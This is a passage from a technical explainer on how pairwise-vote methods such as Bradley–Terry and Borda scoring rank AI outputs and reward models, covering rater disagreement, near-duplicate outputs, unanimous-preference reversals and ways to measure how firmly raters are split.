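To test more realistic preferences, the researchers simulated a population from Arena votes on 20 leading systems. They divided the simulated users into 20 groups, one for each of the largest prompt categories, and gave each group a typical ranking based on the votes in its category. Individual users' rankings varied randomly around their group's ranking. With slight variation, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it failed only for the top five, and with large variation it passed in every case, because no large group of like-minded users remained.

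*Pluralistic Leaderboards* attributes these failures to differences between users, but the simulated groups come from categories of prompt. The simulation therefore shows what happens when people use chatbots for different tasks, but not how often real users with the same prompt disagree strongly enough to cause a failure.

The paper also presents a ranking method that fills the list in rounds, each time choosing systems to suit the users whom earlier choices served poorly. It passed the test in every version of the simulation, but the proven guarantee for a single top k is weaker, at roughly 16 times the 1/k limit. The method requires asking each user about several pairs, chosen based on earlier answers, so a leaderboard couldn't simply apply it to its existing votes.

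### When votes are few or opponents differ

The result of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited votes, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and scores that can be set independently for each output. Real data often violate all three assumptions.

With few votes, the scores follow the Borda scores of the sample, which may differ from those of the population. Suppose a randomly chosen rater casts each vote in the four-output example. L would finish ahead of M in about one sample in six with ten votes per pair, and in fewer than one in 200 with 100 votes per pair. Reward models are often trained on far less data per output than this. Procaccia and colleagues note that developers may generate new responses for every comparison, so that each response appears in only one.

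An uneven mix of opponents can change the ranking, no matter how many votes there are. Suppose M left a leaderboard before A arrived, so nobody compared the two. M and A would then have identical records, each winning 45% of votes against L and 55% against R. Bradley–Terry would give L 1026 points, M and A 1000 each, and R 974, so L would overtake M even though no rater's opinions had changed.

If M and A met rarely, Arena's reweighting would restore the influence of their few contests, but a pair that never met has no contests to reweight.

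If the votes followed a Bradley–Terry model, any set of comparisons that linked all the outputs would lead to the same scores given enough votes, and uneven pairings would affect only their precision. Disagreement among raters can make the votes depart from the model, as it does here, and the scores then depend on which outputs were compared with which.

### Near-duplicates

The result also depends on which outputs are compared. A comes directly below M in both groups' rankings, so it could be a slightly worse paraphrase of M. Without A, the Borda scores would be 0.55 for L, 0.50 for M and 0.45 for R. Adding A raises M's score to 0.667 and puts M first, although no rater has changed their mind about L, M or R.

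Voting theorists have studied this problem since at least 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman proposed that a good rule should be independent of clones, meaning that adding a near-copy of one candidate should not change which of the others wins. Borda's rule fails this test. By contrast, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves that a new competitor can't move the existing scores very far when votes follow a Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them.

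How much A helps M depends on how often M beats A. M overtakes L once more than 65% of raters prefer M to A. There is evidence that votes between two near-copies can be quite one-sided. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the log-odds for votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicted, so a predicted win rate of 70% would really be 76%. For different sizes of the same generation of model, the ratio was 1.26. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

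Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people compare similar answers on the few details that differ, so a small advantage decides the vote. Versions of one model also tied more often than unrelated models did (44% versus 35%). In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the effect was in the same direction but weaker. These results are for systems across many prompts, so they don't establish how raters would vote on two paraphrases of one answer.

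Near-copies of an answer can distort the scores even when raters split evenly between the copies, because each copy changes the mix of opponents. Eight near-copies of L would be enough to put L above M in the original example. This matters in practice because language models tend to produce many variations on a few popular answers.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard method of fitting scores isn't robust to near-copies, and proposed giving less weight to outputs that have many similar outputs in the data. They represent each output as a point in a space where similar outputs lie close together. An output's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other output in the data. They then weight each comparison by the product of its two outputs' weights.

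In one illustration, three outputs occupy corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third output brings their combined weight to 0.42, while the other two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The fitted scores then rank outputs by a weighted average win rate. The method therefore still uses Borda's rule, but it weights the opponents so that an answer doesn't gain extra influence by appearing in many versions.

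Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini. The model also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-copies. The averages hardly changed with the weighted method. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't show how common the problem is, and that real descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct categories.

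The guarantee relies on raters being nearly indifferent between near-copies, but in the four-output example all 100 raters prefer M to A. If M and A shared a single output's weight, M would still lead L by 58.3% to 53.3%, counting each output's imaginary contest with itself as half a win. The weighting only raises the win rate M needs over A to lead L from 65% to 70%. Its effect also depends on how the developer measures similarity, and two answers with nearly the same wording can differ in one important fact.

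### How a score can reverse a unanimous preference

When each output has its own free score, Bradley–Terry always scores output M above output A if every rater prefers M to A. Any rater who prefers A to a third output also prefers M to it, so M has at least as many wins as A against the other outputs, and M also wins their direct comparison.

A reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text instead of setting each one independently. Changing the score of one output therefore changes the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, and proves that the best-fitting score can rank output B above output A even when every rater prefers A.

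To illustrate the construction, suppose a model scores outputs by length and warmth. Sixty raters give the two equal weight and add them, while 40 care only about brevity.

| Output | Length | Warmth | Rank for 60 raters | Rank for 40 raters | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 1st | 3rd | 1047 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 2nd | 2nd | 1000 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 3rd | 1st | 953 |

X beats both of the others with 60% of the votes, and Y beats Z with 60%, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, 47 points apart. X and Y differ only by one unit of length, so that unit must be worth 47 points. Y and Z differ by one unit of length and one of warmth, but their gap is also 47 points, so the weight on warmth must be zero.

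A new output, Z′, has a length of 0.9 and a warmth of 0.2. The 60 raters prefer it to Z because its total is 1.1 instead of 1.0, and the other 40 prefer it because it is shorter. The model adds nothing for the extra warmth and subtracts 4.7 points for the shorter length, so it scores Z′ below Z.

In this example the data include no votes on Z′, but Ge and colleagues show that the reversal can also happen when the data include the unanimous votes. They add a copy of each of the three outputs, altered so slightly that the best weights hardly change. The same failure affects a wide family of fitting methods that includes Bradley–Terry. Taking the majority's answer first doesn't solve the problem either, because every linear method that uses only the majority results will reverse some unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues found a version of Copeland's rule that avoids the problem. It rules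 out any ranking that contradicts a unanimous vote, then chooses among the rest.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why the votes on Z and Z′ have so little influence. When raters disagree about a pair, a wider gap between the scores fits some votes better and others worse, which keeps the weights small. The fit therefore has a limited amount of weight to distribute, and comparisons between very different outputs, or along directions that come up often, most affect how it is distributed. Z and Z′ are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the loss.

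Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible scores, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some simple neural networks with limits on their size and weights. They rule it out for linear scores under idealised conditions, including comparisons that cover every direction in the feature space evenly and outputs that are always the same distance apart. This suggests that developers might reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which pairs to show raters.

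All of these results rest on constructed examples, and none measures how often real reward models reverse a unanimous preference. Many reward models also learn their features during training instead of keeping them fixed, as Halpern and colleagues point out, so the linear case is a simplification. Large groups of raters rarely agree completely, but Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a few principles can easily all favour the same response.

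## Do these scores put contested outputs below middling ones?

These scores sometimes put contested outputs below middling ones, but disagreement alone doesn't lower an output's score. Borda and Bradley–Terry scores tend to put a contested output near the middle of the ranking, below outputs that most raters find fairly good and above outputs that most find fairly poor. Its exact position depends on how many raters like it and which other outputs are being compared. The scores don't take into account how strongly raters feel.

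### An even split

Suppose 100 raters rank five outputs. Half of them rank one output first and the other half rank it last, while all 100 rank a second output third. Borda's rule gives four points for first place, two for third and none for last, so the contested output gets 50 × 4 = 200 points and the middling output gets 100 × 2 = 200. Each wins half of its pairwise comparisons, for a Borda score of 0.5, so Bradley–Terry also gives them equal scores when every pair has the same number of votes.

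If a single rater moved the contested output from last place to first, it would have 204 points and take the lead. The scores depend only on an output's average position, so the split itself doesn't affect them. An output ranked first by 50 raters and last by the other 50 has an average position of third.

### Strong and weak preferences

An average position doesn't reflect how strongly raters prefer one output to another. Suppose 100 raters compare an output with a second one that they all value at 5.

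| Value of the output to raters | Mean value | Win rate over the rival | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for 40 raters, 4 for 60 raters | 6.4 | 40% | −70 |
| 6 for 60 raters, 0 for 40 raters | 3.6 | 60% | +70 |

In the first row, 40 raters prefer the output by five points each and 60 prefer the rival by one. The output has the higher mean but loses. In the second row, 60 raters prefer the output by one point each and 40 prefer the rival by five, so the output wins despite its lower mean. A joke would fit the second row if 60 people found it slightly better than a plain reply and 40 found it deeply insulting.

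So ignoring how strongly raters feel hurts contested outputs that have a few enthusiasts and many mild opponents, and helps those that have many mild supporters and a few strong opponents.

The Pell Grant example from Siththaranjan and colleagues follows the first pattern. If the high-income majority makes up 80% of users, information about the grant gets 20% of the votes, which puts it 241 Elo points behind. But its mean value is higher if each low-income student gains more than four times as much from it as each high-income student loses. In that case, a model trained on numerical ratings of how much each user valued the information would score it higher.

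In both rows, the majority prefers the output with the lower mean, but majority voting is not always to blame. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry can rank outputs differently from their means even when the majority prefers the output with the higher mean in every pair. The four outputs from the previous section can illustrate this, with values chosen to fit the two groups' rankings.

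| Output | Value to the 55 raters | Value to the 45 raters | Mean value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| M | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.667 |
| A | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.333 |
| R | 0 | 8 | 3.6 | 0.45 |

In every pair, most raters prefer the output with the higher mean, but Bradley–Terry reverses two of these preferences by ranking M above L and R above A. As a result, the contested output with the best mean drops a place and the one with the worst mean gains a place.

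### An average of percentiles

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula that explains why this happens. Let u(a, z) be the value of output a to rater z, and let F_z(u) be the share of all outputs that rater z values at u or less. Then

Borda(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a, z))],

where E_z is the average over raters. In words, find the percentile at which each rater places the output among all the outputs, then average those percentiles. The mean value is E_z[u(a, z)], which averages the values themselves. The only difference is that Borda's rule converts each value to a percentile first.

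This conversion compresses extreme opinions. If a rater's values follow a bell curve, most outputs lie near the middle, where a small rise in value moves an output past many others, while the same rise near the top moves it past few. The percentiles below are for a rater whose values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Value | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
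| Percentile | 0.003 | 15.9 | 50 | 84.1 | 97.7 | 99.997 |

Raising an output's value from 0 to 1 adds 34 percentile points, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only about two. Suppose half of the raters value an output at 4 and the other half value it at −1. Its mean value is 1.5, but its average percentile is only 57.9. An output that every rater values at 0.5 has an average percentile of 69.1, so it ranks higher even though its mean value is a third as large.

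The same compression limits how much an output's score falls when some raters detest it. If half the raters value an output at 1 and half at −4, its mean is −1.5, but its average percentile is 42.1. It therefore scores higher than an output that everyone values at −0.5, whose average percentile is 30.9.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect on simulated votes. They gave each output a number a, evenly distributed between 0 and 1. All raters valued outputs with a below 0.8 at a. The other outputs were contested, with half of the raters valuing them at 2a and half at 0. Each output's mean value was therefore a, so the contested outputs had the highest means.

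A contested output with a mean of 0.9 has a Borda score of 0.50. Raters who like contested outputs place it at the 90th percentile, behind only the outputs between 0.9 and 1. The other raters value every contested output at 0, so the contested fifth ties for last place. Counting each tie as half a win puts the output at the 10th percentile for these raters.

An uncontested output with a mean of 0.4 has the same Borda score as the contested output, 0.50, although its mean is less than half as high. Raters who like contested outputs place it at the 40th percentile. The others place it at the 60th because they also rank the contested fifth of outputs below it.

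| Mean of contested output | Borda score | Mean of an uncontested output with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Uncontested outputs with means between 0.45 and 0.8 make up 35% of the total, and all of them rank above the best contested output. When the researchers trained a standard preference model on the simulated votes, its scores closely followed the Borda scores but not the means.

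In the example, the contested outputs had the highest means, where the compression does the most harm. Giving them the lowest means instead reverses the result. A contested output with a mean of 0.1 would tie with an uncontested one at 0.6.

### The pull toward the middle

Real opinions seldom fall into two exact halves. Thurstone's full model, which gives each output its own spread, covers the case where opinions vary more gradually. Suppose an output's value varies across raters around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The value of each opponent varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a rater's opinion of the output is unrelated to their opinion of the opponent. The model then gives the output a win rate of

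Φ( μ / √(σ² + 1) ).

When μ and σ are both 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or 0.71, which gives a win rate of 76.0% and a lead of 200 Elo points over the field. Raising σ to 3 reduces the fraction to 1/√10, or 0.32. The win rate falls to 62.4% and the lead to 88 points, even though the mean hasn't changed.

| Mean value | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 1 | Spread of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +257 | +200 | +88 |
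| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −257 | −200 | −88 |

The spread appears only in the denominator, so a larger spread brings the win rate closer to 50%. This lowers the win rate of contested outputs whose mean is above the field's and raises it for those whose mean is below.

The effect is large enough to reorder outputs. An output with a spread of 3 needs a mean of 2.24 to match the score of one with a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. An output can also score lower than one it beats in a direct contest. In this model, an output with a mean of 1 and a spread of 3 gets 56% of the votes against one with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1, but against the field the first scores +88 and the second +99.

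Most users of a ranking are looking for the best outputs, so the losses at the top matter more to them than the gains at the bottom. Training a language model on a reward model's scores can then magnify a small gap in scores. In the ideal result described by Halpern and colleagues, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), up to a common factor, where r is the response's score and β sets how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

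The outputs with a mean of 1 and spreads of 1 and 3 are 112 Elo points apart, or 0.65 in log-odds. If the original model produced both equally often, the trained model would produce the less contested one 1.9 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 25 times as often when β is 5.

The pull changes the order only when some outputs are more contested than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry ranks outputs by their mean values if opinions vary around the mean in the same way for every output, and independently from one output to the next. The proof also requires a mild condition that rules out some unusual distributions. A contested output by definition divides raters more than a middling one does, so opinions about the two don't vary in the same way and the result doesn't cover that comparison.

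Because the bell curve is symmetrical, assuming it also means that the output with the higher mean always gets more than half of the votes. This can fail when opinions are lopsided. In the earlier example where 40 raters valued an output at 10 and 60 valued it at 4, that output had the higher mean but lost.

Raters' opinions of two outputs may also be related. In *Judge : Don't Vote!*, Balinski and Laraki argue that voters should grade candidates instead of ranking them, and give an example with two candidates.

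| | Good | Pass | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Second candidate | 35% | 30% | 35% |

The first candidate has more Goods and fewer Bads, while the second is slightly more contested. These totals don't determine who wins a vote between them, because that depends on how each voter graded both candidates. Balinski and Laraki show one arrangement of the same grades in which the first candidate gets 65% of the votes (108 Elo points ahead) and another in which the second gets 60% (putting the first 70 points behind).

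In the second arrangement, 60% of voters put the second candidate one grade higher than the first. The other 40% put the first candidate higher, 35% by two grades and 5% by one. So even an evaluator who knew exactly how contested each output was couldn't always predict which would win.

### What else is in the field

The percentile formula also explains the reversal in the previous section, where L overtakes M once A is removed. L is at the top or bottom of every rater's ranking whatever other outputs are included, so its Borda score doesn't change. M's score drops because A is the one output that every rater ranks below M.

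The Bradley–Terry scores change in the same way. Removing A lowers M's score from 1092 to 1000, but L's only from 1027 to 1023.

Adding more middling outputs has the opposite effect. Suppose every rater ranks them in the same order, between L and R.

| Number of middling outputs | Best middling output | L | R | Worst middling output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.333 |
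| 4 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

L and R stay near 0.5 while the middling outputs' scores spread out on both sides. To outrank the best middling output, L needs first places from more than half of the raters when there is one middling output, more than two-thirds when there are two, and more than nine-tenths when there are nine. The majority a contested output needs therefore depends on the other outputs in the comparison. If raters also disagreed about the order of the middling outputs, the scores of those outputs would be closer together and L would need less support.

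Balinski and Laraki reproduce the marks that nine judges gave the six leading men in the short program at the 2001 Four Continents Figure Skating Championships. Seven judges placed Weiss fourth or fifth of the six, so he was fairly middling. Tamura was more contested, since two judges placed him second and four placed him last. The table shows both men's Borda points among different groups of skaters.

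| Skaters included | Weiss | Tamura |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss, Tamura and Honda | 10 | 8 |
| The same three and Savoie | 13 | 12 |
| All six | 14 | 14 |

Weiss's lead disappears as stronger skaters join, although six of the nine judges prefer him to Tamura throughout. The judges who liked Tamura also placed him above some of the stronger skaters. Tamura earned six points against Savoie and the second-best skater, Li, while Weiss earned four. This fits Thurstone's model, where a contested output does relatively better against strong opponents. Weiss also had the higher average mark, at 10.73 to Tamura's 10.64, and adding other skaters doesn't change either average.

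### Does Borda's rule reward blandness?

Halpern and colleagues say Borda's rule favours broad acceptability over deep support, because it selects a compromise that no group of raters strongly objects to and ranks polarising responses lower. They also report a classic criticism, which they credit to a 2010 book by Balinski and Laraki, that the rule can systematically favour bland responses over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

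The results above support the claim that these scores put contested outputs below middling ones when the contested outputs are near the top of a ranking and the field contains weaker middling outputs. L loses to M in this way, but R outranks A. L also outranks M once A is removed, and would outrank M with A present if more than two-thirds of raters ranked L first. An output that every rater places exactly in the middle scores 0.5, so any output that more than half of the raters rank first will beat it. M scores higher because all 100 raters prefer it to A. The rule therefore favours an output that many people rank second, whether or not it is bland.

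The rule can also pick a winner that some group strongly objects to. An output that 60 raters valued at 6 and 40 valued at 0 beat a rival that everyone valued at 5.

The criticism comes from elections, where there is some evidence to test it. In *Election by Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki (2011) used 1,733 ballots from an experiment during the 2007 French presidential election. Voters in three precincts of Orsay, a town near Paris, graded all twelve candidates on a scale from "to Reject" to "Excellent".

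François Bayrou was the centrist among the three main candidates, and voters who favoured one of his rivals rarely objected to him. Of those who gave their highest grade to Ségolène Royal, 6% gave Bayrou the lowest grade, while 45% gave it to Nicolas Sarkozy.

The researchers selected 501 ballots that resembled the national vote, drew 10,000 random samples of 201 ballots from them, and worked out who would win each sample under various voting rules. Bayrou had come third in the real first round with 18.6% of the vote.

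| Rule | Bayrou's wins with three candidates | Bayrou's wins with twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 8,659 | 9,976 |
| Highest average grade | 9,444 | 9,463 |

Adding nine minor candidates made Bayrou almost certain to win under Borda's rule, because most voters placed him above nearly all of them. A helps M for the same reason. Bayrou's results under the average grade hardly changed. These results support the claim that a long list of weak candidates helps a centrist under Borda's rule.

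It gives less support to the idea that Borda's rule elects bland candidates whom voters don't value highly. Bayrou usually had the highest average grade too, and with only three candidates, averaging the grades elected him more often than Borda's rule did. The 10,000 samples all come from the same 501 ballots, so they are evidence about only one election. Balinski and Laraki would also object to the comparison, since they don't think averaging grades makes sense when their numerical values are arbitrary.

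### In defence of broad acceptability

Some evaluators may want a rule that favours compromise. A chatbot that gives the same kind of answer to millions of people might do better to satisfy most of them than to delight half and anger the rest. *Voting for Compromises* reports experiments in which Borda's rule favoured equitable and efficient outcomes and avoided extreme ones. So did approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like.

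Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving more weight to extreme values would help the low-income students in their example, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Suppose ten raters value an abusive reply at 100 and the other 90 value it at 0, while everyone values a polite reply at 5. The abusive reply has a mean value of 10, twice that of the polite one, but it loses the vote 90–10.

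People can also exaggerate how strongly they feel. In the skating example, Balinski and Laraki found that if average marks had decided the result, any one of the nine judges could have produced the exact final order they wanted by changing only their own marks, without changing how they ranked the skaters. Pairwise votes depend only on each judge's ranking, so the same exaggeration would not have changed those votes. Borda's rule still rewards raters who misreport their rankings, but a rater can't gain influence just by claiming to care more.

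These are good reasons to want a compromise or to cap the influence of strong feelings, but they are weaker as a defence of Bradley–Terry scores, which don't reliably pick the compromise. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the raters and 1 to the other half. Both have a mean value of 2. Someone who wanted broad approval might use Nash welfare, which multiplies the raters' values instead of adding them. For one rater from each half, the first response gives 2 × 2 = 4 and the second gives 3 × 1 = 3, so Nash welfare favours the first. In a pairwise vote, the two responses tie because half of the raters prefer each.

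When Bradley–Terry picks the compromise, it may do so only because of a third output. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago lists two principles that people bring to debates about voting rules. One is that a compromise is better than either of two opposing extremes. The other is that voters' feelings about a third candidate shouldn't affect a choice between two serious ones. In the running example, Bradley–Terry satisfies the first principle only by violating the second, because M ranks above L only when A is also included.

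## Can pairwise votes show how strongly raters are split?

Anonymous votes on a single pair can't show whether raters are firmly divided or just undecided, no matter how many people vote. Votes on many outputs provide some evidence, and two linked answers from the same rater can often show which is true. How much each rater cares is harder to establish and usually requires a different kind of question.

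Suppose 100 raters compare two outputs and split 50–50. They may all have no preference and pick at random, or 50 may always choose the first output and 50 the second. With one vote per rater, both populations produce the same data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that any test based on such votes must be wrong at least half of the time for one of the two populations.

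### Asking the same question twice

An evaluator can tell the two populations apart by showing each rater the same pair again. Raters who choose at random repeat their first answer half the time, while members of firm camps nearly always repeat it.

Asking each rater the same question twice also distinguishes firm disagreement from inconsistent answers when the vote is lopsided. In the earlier Elo example, output A won 64% of its votes. If 64% of raters always picked A and the rest never did, every rater's two answers would match. If each rater instead picked A 64% of the time, only 54% of raters would give matching answers.

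Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a measurement. For each rater, let m be the chance of choosing one output minus the chance of choosing the other. They define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance of m across raters, and show that

τ/2 = D_different − D_same,

where D_different is how often two different raters disagree about the pair, and D_same is how often one rater's two answers differ. Suppose 50 of 100 raters choose at random and the rest form two firm camps of 25. Different raters then disagree 50% of the time, while 25% of the repeated answers differ, so τ is 0.5. It would be 1 if everyone belonged to one of two equal camps, and 0 if everyone chose at random.

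One vote per rater gives only an upper limit on τ. In a 90–10 vote, two randomly chosen raters disagree 18% of the time, so τ can't exceed 0.36. In a 50–50 vote, τ could be anything from 0 to 1.

Raters who think two outputs are equally good will guess if they have to choose one. Repeating the question doesn't distinguish them from raters who form a preference each time but keep wavering. Adding a "tie" option separates the two groups.

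| Raters | Vote | A rater's two answers match | Raters choose "tie" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All waver between the outputs | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50–50 | 100% | 0% |
| All think the outputs are equal and guess | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues simulated comparisons that each called for one of three responses: averaging out noise, tailoring outputs to different users, or asking for more information. With 512 ordinary votes per comparison, a rule for choosing the right response did little better than guessing. Repeating questions or allowing ties each helped in some cases, but only doing both reliably identified all three kinds of comparison. The researchers built the simulation to match their theory, so it doesn't show how real raters would behave.

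Repeating a question requires an extra vote, but a sample of raters is enough. With 100 raters, the share of matching answers has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to easily distinguish 50% from nearly 100%.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes a rater's two answers are linked only by the rater's opinion. A rater who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make indecision look like conviction. Someone who always clicks the reply on the left will also seem consistent unless the evaluator swaps the replies, in which case their two answers will never match. Waiting longer between the questions makes the first answer harder to remember but gives raters more time to change their minds.

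Even a perfect measurement of τ would show only how firm a split is. It would not show how strongly raters feel about it, because a rater who cares little about length may still pick the shorter of two replies every time.

### Why more votes don't reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited anonymous votes on every pair can fail to reveal which output has the higher average value. Their proof uses two outputs, one of which is worth 0 to every rater. The table shows two possibilities for the other output's value.

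| Value to half of the raters | Value to the other half | Mean value | Win rate over the output worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

The votes are identical in both rows, so an algorithm that sees only the votes has to give the same scores in both. Whichever output it puts ahead, it will be wrong in one row. Asking everyone twice wouldn't help, because every rater in both rows has a firm preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also concludes that developers can't learn average values from anonymous preferences.

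The theorem means that the votes alone can't confirm that fitted scores give the right order, though the order may still be right. The most value that could be lost through a wrong order depends on the rule for choosing outputs.

Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to how the strength of a preference affects the vote. Suppose a rater values one output by d more than another and chooses it with probability F(d). If F were a straight line, doubling d would move that probability twice as far from 50%, and the overall win rate would reveal the average of d. But probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so F has to flatten out if preferences can be arbitrarily strong. In the proof above, a rater with any preference at all is certain to vote for the preferred output.

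With the Bradley–Terry curve, stronger preferences do lead to more consistent votes, but with diminishing returns.

| Number of raters | Extra value of the output to each | Chance that each chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3 | 95% |
| 90 | −0.2 | 45% |

These raters give the output 50% of the votes overall, and its average advantage is 0.12. The ten enthusiasts feel 15 times as strongly as the others, but their vote share is only about nine times as far from 50%. If both groups' advantage values changed sign, the output would still get 50% of the votes, but its average advantage would be −0.12.

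Asking each rater the same question twice could help here if real raters followed this curve. The enthusiasts' two answers would match 91% of the time, compared with about 50% for everyone else. Repetition would barely help to tell very strong preferences apart, since answers would match 99.5% of the time with an advantage of 6 and practically always with an advantage of 12.

### Flat win rates

Votes on many outputs can reveal more about a split among raters than votes on one pair. In the running example, L wins 55% of its votes against M and 55% against A, even though all 100 raters prefer M to A. If everyone judged by the same standard, L should do better against A than against M.

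The Bradley–Terry model makes this expectation precise, because odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose L beats M with 55% of the votes, or odds of 11 to 9, and M beats A with 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying these gives L odds of 11 to 1 over A, so L should win about 92% of the votes between them. If L won only 55%, that would be a sign that something other than ordinary differences in quality was affecting the votes.

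When everyone prefers M to A, anyone who ranks L above M must also rank it above A. The share of raters who place L between them is therefore

P(L ≻ A) − P(L ≻ M) = 55% − 55% = 0.

Suppose 100 raters compare every pair among three outputs, A, B and L. All of them prefer B to A, and L wins 55% of its votes against each. If each rater has a consistent ranking, 55 raters must place L above both A and B, and 45 must place it below both, so L is contested. If L had won 95% of its votes against A and still 55% against B, 40 raters would have placed it between the two.

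The same win rates could come from random judgments. If L were in a language none of the raters could read, they might choose it about half the time against any opponent, or slightly more often if it looked impressive. A flat row in the table therefore suggests that an output is either contested or randomly judged, but doesn't show which.

A flat row is also weaker evidence when raters disagree about the opponents. System f in the earlier example had a flat row even when every user ranked it fourth. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a smaller example with three outputs, which could look like this for the three answers to the biology question.

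| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the raters | Bare option > one-line reason > full explanation | One-line reason > bare option > full explanation |
| The other half | Full explanation > one-line reason > bare option | Full explanation > bare option > one-line reason |
| Win rate in every pair | 50% | 50% |
| Answer that everyone ranks second | One-line reason | Bare option |

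The one-line reason is a compromise in population 1 and contested in population 2, but the win rates are the same in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that, among voting rules that award points for each place in a ranking, only Borda's rule can be computed from win rates alone. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a table of win rates how many raters rank an output first. The table gives only an upper limit, because the share of raters who rank an output first can't exceed its lowest win rate. For M the limit is 45%, though nobody ranks it first.

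Some scoring methods estimate the spread of opinion from anonymous votes anyway, by assuming that raters' opinions follow a particular pattern.

### Two comparisons from each rater

Linking each rater's votes can show whether L is contested or randomly judged. An evaluator could ask every rater to compare L with M and then with A. If L is contested, each of the 100 raters will give the same verdict on L both times. If each rater picks L at random 55% of the time, about half will choose it in one comparison but not the other.

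Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general result in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They assume that an output's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and warmth, and that raters differ only in their weights. They also assume that an evaluator can find a pair of outputs that differs in any chosen combination of features. One comparison per rater is then enough to find the average weights, and therefore the output with the highest mean value, but not how widely the weights vary.

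The result about averages is compatible with the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because Ge and colleagues give every rater the same overall strength of feeling. They do this by requiring the squares of each rater's weights to add up to 1. A rater who cares little about length must then care more about something else, and votes on other pairs can reveal what it is.

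Without that requirement, some raters could care more than others about everything. Multiplying all of a rater's values by ten wouldn't change which output they preferred in any pair, so the difference couldn't be detected from their votes. The requirement is hard to defend when some people have much more at stake, as low-income students do in the Pell Grant example.

The limits of single comparisons are clearest when two equally large groups of raters want opposite things. Suppose half the raters want long replies, half want short ones, and none care about warmth. Or suppose they are evenly split over warmth and don't care about length.

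| | Raters divided over length | Raters divided over warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer a long, warm reply to a short, cold one | 50% | 50% |
| Raters who prefer a long, cold reply to a short, warm one | 50% | 50% |
| Raters who choose the same length both times | 100% | 0% |

Because the two camps' votes cancel out on every question, you need at least two answers from the same rater to see what the camps disagree about. A developer who wanted to avoid controversy could then aim for a medium length if raters were divided over length, or a moderate tone if they were divided over warmth.

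Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater reveal the full distribution of weights, however complicated it is. Two raters with opposite weights give opposite answers, which cancel out in an average. But if we code the answers as 1 and −1 and multiply each rater's two answers together, both raters have the same product, because flipping both signs leaves it unchanged. The products therefore contain information about the spread of weights that single votes don't.

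The result also extends to raters who choose with some randomness. The number of raters needed grows with the number of features and the precision required. The result also depends on having the right features. If raters disagreed about humour and the model had no feature related to it, the disagreement might look like noise.

Halpern and colleagues report that Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for raters who choose according to a Bradley–Terry model. One comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but two comparisons per rater can reveal the distribution of preferences under mild conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) and Saravanan and colleagues instead describe the remedy in that work as ternary or otherwise richer feedback. This may be compatible with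 Halpern and colleagues' description, because a ranking of three outputs contains several linked comparisons.

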